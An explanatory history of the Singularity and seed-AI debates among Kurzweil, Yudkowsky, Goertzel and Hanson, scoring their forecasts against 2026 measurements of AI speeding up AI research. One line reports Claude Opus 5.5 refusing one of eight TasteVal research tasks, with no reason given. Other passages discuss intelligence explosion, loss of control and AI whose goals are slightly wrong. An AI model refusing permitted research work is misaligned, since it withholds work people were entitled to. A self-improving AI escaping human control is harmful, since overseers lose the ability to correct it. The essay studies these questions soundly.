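The first responses AI researchers published in their own journals were to Kurzweil, author of the bestselling book *The Singularity Is Near*. In July 2006 he was an invited speaker at a symposium for AAAI's fellows. In the title of his talk, which Chao and Aggarwal (2006) recorded in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he promised that within a quarter of a century computers would be able to pass the Turing test by conversing indistinguishably from a person.

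That year Drew McDermott, who had worried in 1976 about AI's closeness to "crackpottery", published a seven-page criticism in *Artificial Intelligence*, *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). Goertzel answered in the same journal the next year, at nearly twice the length, with *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). A summary by Proulx (2007) lists three of McDermott's objections:

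- Kurzweil had not proved that a Singularity was on its way.
- Scanning a brain into a computer would not explain how it produces intelligence.
- Machines could not go on increasing their abilities without limit.

The last objection is part of the debate that More, Hanson and Yudkowsky had started on the Extropians list eight years earlier. The second objection did not apply to Yudkowsky or Goertzel, since neither planned to scan a brain.

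Goertzel agreed that Kurzweil was too confident and wanted him to give ranges instead of dates. He proposed a different path to general AI, through programs that controlled characters in online virtual worlds. Talking parrots in Second Life, for example, could learn language from thousands of users. He concluded that general AI might be achievable "within our lifetimes", in Proulx's words. This claim was far weaker than the schedule he had published for Webmind in 2001.

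In the journal, Goertzel also described two of Yudkowsky's ideas as possible futures. In the "Sysop Scenario", an AI runs the world much as an administrator runs a computer network, and stops people from harming one another. In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", an AI does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Both ideas are about what a superhuman AI should do. There was still no proper academic review of whether a small team could build one soon, the question on which the critics of 1998–2001 had spent most of their effort.

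Goertzel (2007) complained of "distressingly little research" on systems that could reflect on themselves and learn creatively, but he had noticed several workshops on human-level intelligence at mainstream AI conferences. He and his allies also set up their own venues. The first full conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Memphis in March 2008, gave builders a place to publish refereed papers, though many of the referees shared the builders' hopes.

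AAAI itself responded through a panel that its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up in 2008. *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Dietterich, who had questioned the explanations for AM's success, and several researchers who appear repeatedly in the contents pages of 1998–2002. None came from the small general-AI projects. The panel talked by e-mail and phone for several months, then met in California in February 2009.

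One of the AAAI panel's three groups considered the pace of AI and the possible loss of control over it. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a coming Singularity. The only Singularity writer they named was Kurzweil. They wrote that the panel had reviewed earlier work on the intelligence explosion, but did not say whose.

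The panel's interim report is the clearest evidence of what leading AI researchers thought, and its conclusions went against Yudkowsky and Goertzel. It is less useful as an argument, because the panel recommended explaining to the public why scientists were comfortable but offered little explanation beyond a remark that AI researchers themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds, much as Finney had asked in 1998 what exactly the machines were supposed to be getting better at.

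One member, David McAllester, later told a correspondent that many people had supported the report's wording, but that he thought nobody should dismiss an AI chain reaction in the next few decades. He added that he was trying his hardest to make it happen.

The panel presented its work in a one-hour session at IJCAI in July 2009, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Three years later, *AI Magazine* published *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), a roadmap for the field by Adams, Arel, Goertzel and other researchers trying to build general AI.

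Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, wrote in slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that members had found them "too alarmist". Five years on, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

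## How the predictions and objections have held up since 2001

Yudkowsky and Goertzel missed every deadline they set between 1998 and 2001. No small team built a seed AI by 2005 or 2010, and no program descended from Webmind reached human-level intelligence. Some forecasts of slower progress from their critics and contemporaries are still unresolved.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
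|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | Target of 2010 for superhuman AI, preferably 2005 | Missed |
| Webmind Inc. | 2001 | AI Engine with human-level intelligence by mid-2002 | Nobody finished it |
| Goertzel | 2001 | With funding, a first version by April 2003 and a rival to people a couple of years later | No version rivalled people |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | About a 90% chance of the Singularity between 2005 and 2020 | It did not happen |
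| Leitl | 2000 | Singularity most likely around 2020 or slightly later, and a surprise if not by 2050 | Open |

Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast is the easiest to score because he gave probabilities. His two conditions, that the institute exist and that no catastrophe occur, were both met. He gave a Singularity after 2020 about a 5% chance. Someone who put 90% on "after 2020 or never" would have given the actual outcome 18 times the probability that he did.

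Yudkowsky's confidence in his own design made an already wrong forecast worse. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity", first written in 1996, which extrapolated computer speeds to reach a date of 2021. Yudkowsky later moved the date to about 2008, largely because he thought he had worked out how to build the AI himself.

Goertzel's schedule for Webmind depended on funding that mostly never came, so nobody tested exactly what he had promised. But fourteen years later, as chairman of Novamente, he wrote that technology was "still pretty far from human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He then expected it in one to two decades, between 2025 and 2035, whereas in 2001 he had expected it in about four years.

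By late 2026 a single program could hold a conversation, write software and do parts of an AI researcher's job. Yudkowsky and Goertzel were wrong about who would build such programs, when and how, but much less wrong about whether anyone could. Their failures therefore do not show that people who thought general AI was impossible or centuries away were right.

### What Yudkowsky and Goertzel said later

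Goertzel recalled that in the Singularity Institute's early years, its supporters thought Yudkowsky might produce a breakthrough "any day now". He heard people say that Yudkowsky might be the only person alive clever enough to make an AI reliably friendly. In Goertzel's view, Yudkowsky then grew steadily more impressed by how hard it was to define "friendly" and to make an AI keep its goals while it changed itself, and came to doubt whether human reasoning was reliable enough for the job. By 2015 the institute was hiring young mathematicians to prove theorems, and nobody around it seemed to expect Yudkowsky to produce a finished AI.

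That is a rival's impression, but Yudkowsky judged himself more harshly. In 2008 he wrote a series of essays about the mistakes of his youth. One essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, describes his realisation that he could have destroyed the world by succeeding in building an AI whose goals were slightly wrong. He mainly retracted the assumption that success would be safe. He still thought a small project might build a self-improving AI that surpassed everyone else, and he defended that view against Hanson at the end of that year.

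Hanson opened *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) by imagining a company with a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

Hanson then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create tools that would help people make better tools. Engelbart's team built a working system and in 1968 demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand. He had seen what was coming decades early and had a skilled team, about as good a start as Yudkowsky could have hoped for. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools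 had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Engelbart's failure is not a clean test, because his money ran out, as Webmind's did. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He wrote that the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output became one of its own inputs, and he thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A mouse helps an engineer edit a document but does not change the engineer's brain. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs should build on their own gains any better than teams of people with tools. The two had disagreed in much the same way in 1998.

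In "I Heart Cyc", Hanson found it odd that Yudkowsky admired EURISKO so much yet dismissed its author's conclusion that programs learn slowly because they know so little. Yudkowsky replied that storing a sentence is not the same as knowing something. He suggested replacing all the English names in such a program with random labels, so that Cyc's Eating(Fred, noon) might become G17(G202, G311), and seeing what the program could still do. It would draw the same inferences, but people would no longer be tempted to say that it understood meals.

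By 2025 Yudkowsky had turned against his original plan of building a superhuman AI as soon as possible. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, argued that nobody should build one with anything like present methods. One of their main arguments is that engineers grow modern AIs through training instead of crafting them, so nobody understands what is inside. Yudkowsky had originally meant, by contrast, to write every part of his AI deliberately.

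Goertzel replied that autumn with an essay, *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, arguing that an AI's values would depend on how people designed it and what they used it for. Ten years earlier, he had already complained that Yudkowsky and Bostrom presented arguments that disaster was possible as if they showed it was likely. Goertzel and Yudkowsky still agreed, as they had in 2001, that AI could surpass people quickly once it reached their level.

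### How the capable systems were built

The general-purpose AIs of 2026 are large neural networks. A network contains billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. Engineers train a language model roughly like this:

1. The computer gives the network a piece of text and has it predict the next word or part of a word.
2. It measures how far the prediction was from what actually came next.
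3. It calculates, for every number in the network, whether raising or lowering that number slightly would have reduced the error.
4. It changes all the numbers a little in the helpful direction, then repeats the process with more text.

Developers then train the network further, for example by rewarding it for solving programming problems.

The third step makes this very different from evolution. An evolutionary algorithm makes a change, tests the result and gets a single score, so it would need about a billion tests to find how each of a billion numbers separately affects the error. Backpropagation, the method used in training, finds all billion effects with roughly the computation of three tests.

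Leitl was therefore right that people would not write a mind by hand, but wrong that only evolution could produce one. Some of his reasoning held up better. In 2002 he thought the rule for updating each element of an AI might be simple, with nearly all the detail in the stored pattern, which is a fair description of a trained network. He had also asked where an AI's builders would get as much information as it takes to specify a baby. They got it from the huge amount of text that people had already written. Samantha Atkins's answer, "So we do a seed", also looks better now, because the program that trains a network is tiny compared with the network it produces.

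Backpropagation was well known by the 1990s, so everyone in these arguments could have chosen it as the most promising approach. Yudkowsky had listed neural networks among AI's big successes, but in 2002 he and Goertzel rejected them as the basis of a general AI. They were right to do so, given the computers they had. Moravec came closest to predicting what happened, because he had noticed that programs trained on examples overtook hand-written ones once computers were fast enough.

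Hanson's view that intelligence takes a huge amount of accumulated detail has also partly held up. The networks contain far more detail than Cyc ever did, but nobody had to type it in or decide how to represent a melted statue. Yudkowsky was right that the form of the knowledge mattered. But his test with random labels now looks less damaging to the idea of learning from symbols, because a language model starts with every word as an arbitrary number and learns from text how the numbers go together.

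Their argument over whether AI needs a few large insights or many small ones is harder to settle. The training method above fits on a page, as Hanson said a big insight should. But reading that page doesn't make anyone nearly as good as the engineers at a leading AI company, which by his test suggests that small insights matter too.

The claim that a small team could do the work has failed most clearly. The companies that built these systems employed large staffs and spent billions of dollars on computers. Yudkowsky's short-lived plan to create an AI industry first came closer to what happened than the plan for a small private team that replaced it.

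### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies now use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for their own work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as models building the next generation of models. He also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hoped the industry would slow down because of the dangers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports how often AI agents complete the research tasks that its staff give them. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% is not a share of all research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the difficult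 coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. OpenAI still called people central to AI development.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published similar measurements. By the second quarter of 2026, its engineers were each contributing about eight times as much code as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

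In another of the company's tests, each new model tries to make a piece of AI training code run faster. This is closer to the old idea of a compiler that improves itself. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. To show self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, the company would also have to show how much the faster code helped it build the next model.

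*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most careful public test of research judgement. It separated choosing experiments from programming them. A model or a human expert received a research problem, such as how to choose training data, and up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The model or expert described an experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result. The model or expert then chose the next experiment.

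The score is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a certain result divided by the time the model needed, so a model that took 10 hours where the expert took 20 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks. On the other seven it scored 2.3 against the best expert on each task, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, had scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 a run on average, while the experts cost $9,123.

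Jaffe and Sherburn found that this efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that, as the newest models reached good answers much sooner. This is the sort of acceleration Yudkowsky predicted. But their score for the quality of the final results, regardless of how much of the 40 hours a model used, doubled about every 15 months throughout.

Of 540 solutions that models submitted and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, none contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, and forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much. The models were also weak at judging results. The best experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any smaller improvement, while one of the leading models rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

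TasteVal's problems come with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, two models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. TasteVal also does not test the choice of which problem to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing this by asking models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for random guessing.

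### From faster research to faster progress

None of these tests measures how much faster AI itself is improving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to find out. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found the company's models improving at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

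Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Yudkowsky had complained that EURISKO's source code was unavailable, and the best evidence on self-improvement is again held by one organisation.

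Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps, with rough numbers:

- Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. AI research speeds up only the second, so methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
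- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work done. Tripling it then takes 3², or nine times, as much work, and doubling it takes four times as much.
- New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She therefore raises her estimate for the present speed-up in researchers' work to about 10 times.

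Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close. But the result depends heavily on the starting figure. If computing power and methods normally contribute equally to progress, and the true acceleration was METR's low figure of 1.1 instead of 2, methods would be improving only 1.2 times as fast. By the same reasoning, researchers would then need to do only about 1.4 times as much work (1.2²).

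Several objections from 1998 appear in this calculation. More had said that even a very fast AI would have to run experiments and wait for the results, which is why a tenfold gain in work gives only a twofold gain in progress. Hanson had said that people make the easy improvements first, and Billy Brown had put the same idea into his formula. They were right that these limits slow progress, but it is still unknown whether they slow it enough to prevent self-reinforcing acceleration. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration does reinforce itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and Lorica reported that METR had found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year.

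### How this differs from a seed AI

Companies that use AI to build better AI have a version of the loop Yudkowsky described. In 1998, Hanson asked for evidence that such feedback would speed up growth. If METR is right that the rate of progress has doubled, this is the first substantial evidence that it can.

Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to rewrite itself. A modern AI's abilities are mostly stored in billions of numbers that neither it nor its makers can read as a programmer reads code. The AI instead works on things such as the training program, the data and the experiments, and the company then trains a new model, leaving the old one unchanged.

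This makes each round slow and expensive. Yudkowsky imagined a program that could test a change to itself almost at once, while a company may need weeks or months and a data centre to find out whether a new design works at full size. People also choose the goals, pay for the computers and decide when to start. The loop involves a whole organisation, which is closer to Hanson's picture of an economy improving its tools than to a single program rewriting its own code.

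Yudkowsky had expected architecture to be the worst bottleneck. AIs can get around part of that problem by editing the training program, which is short and readable. Changing a few lines can change the whole design of the next network. But in TasteVal, most of the better solutions combined published methods without altering them. Solutions that changed the structure of a published method were rare until the 2026 models.
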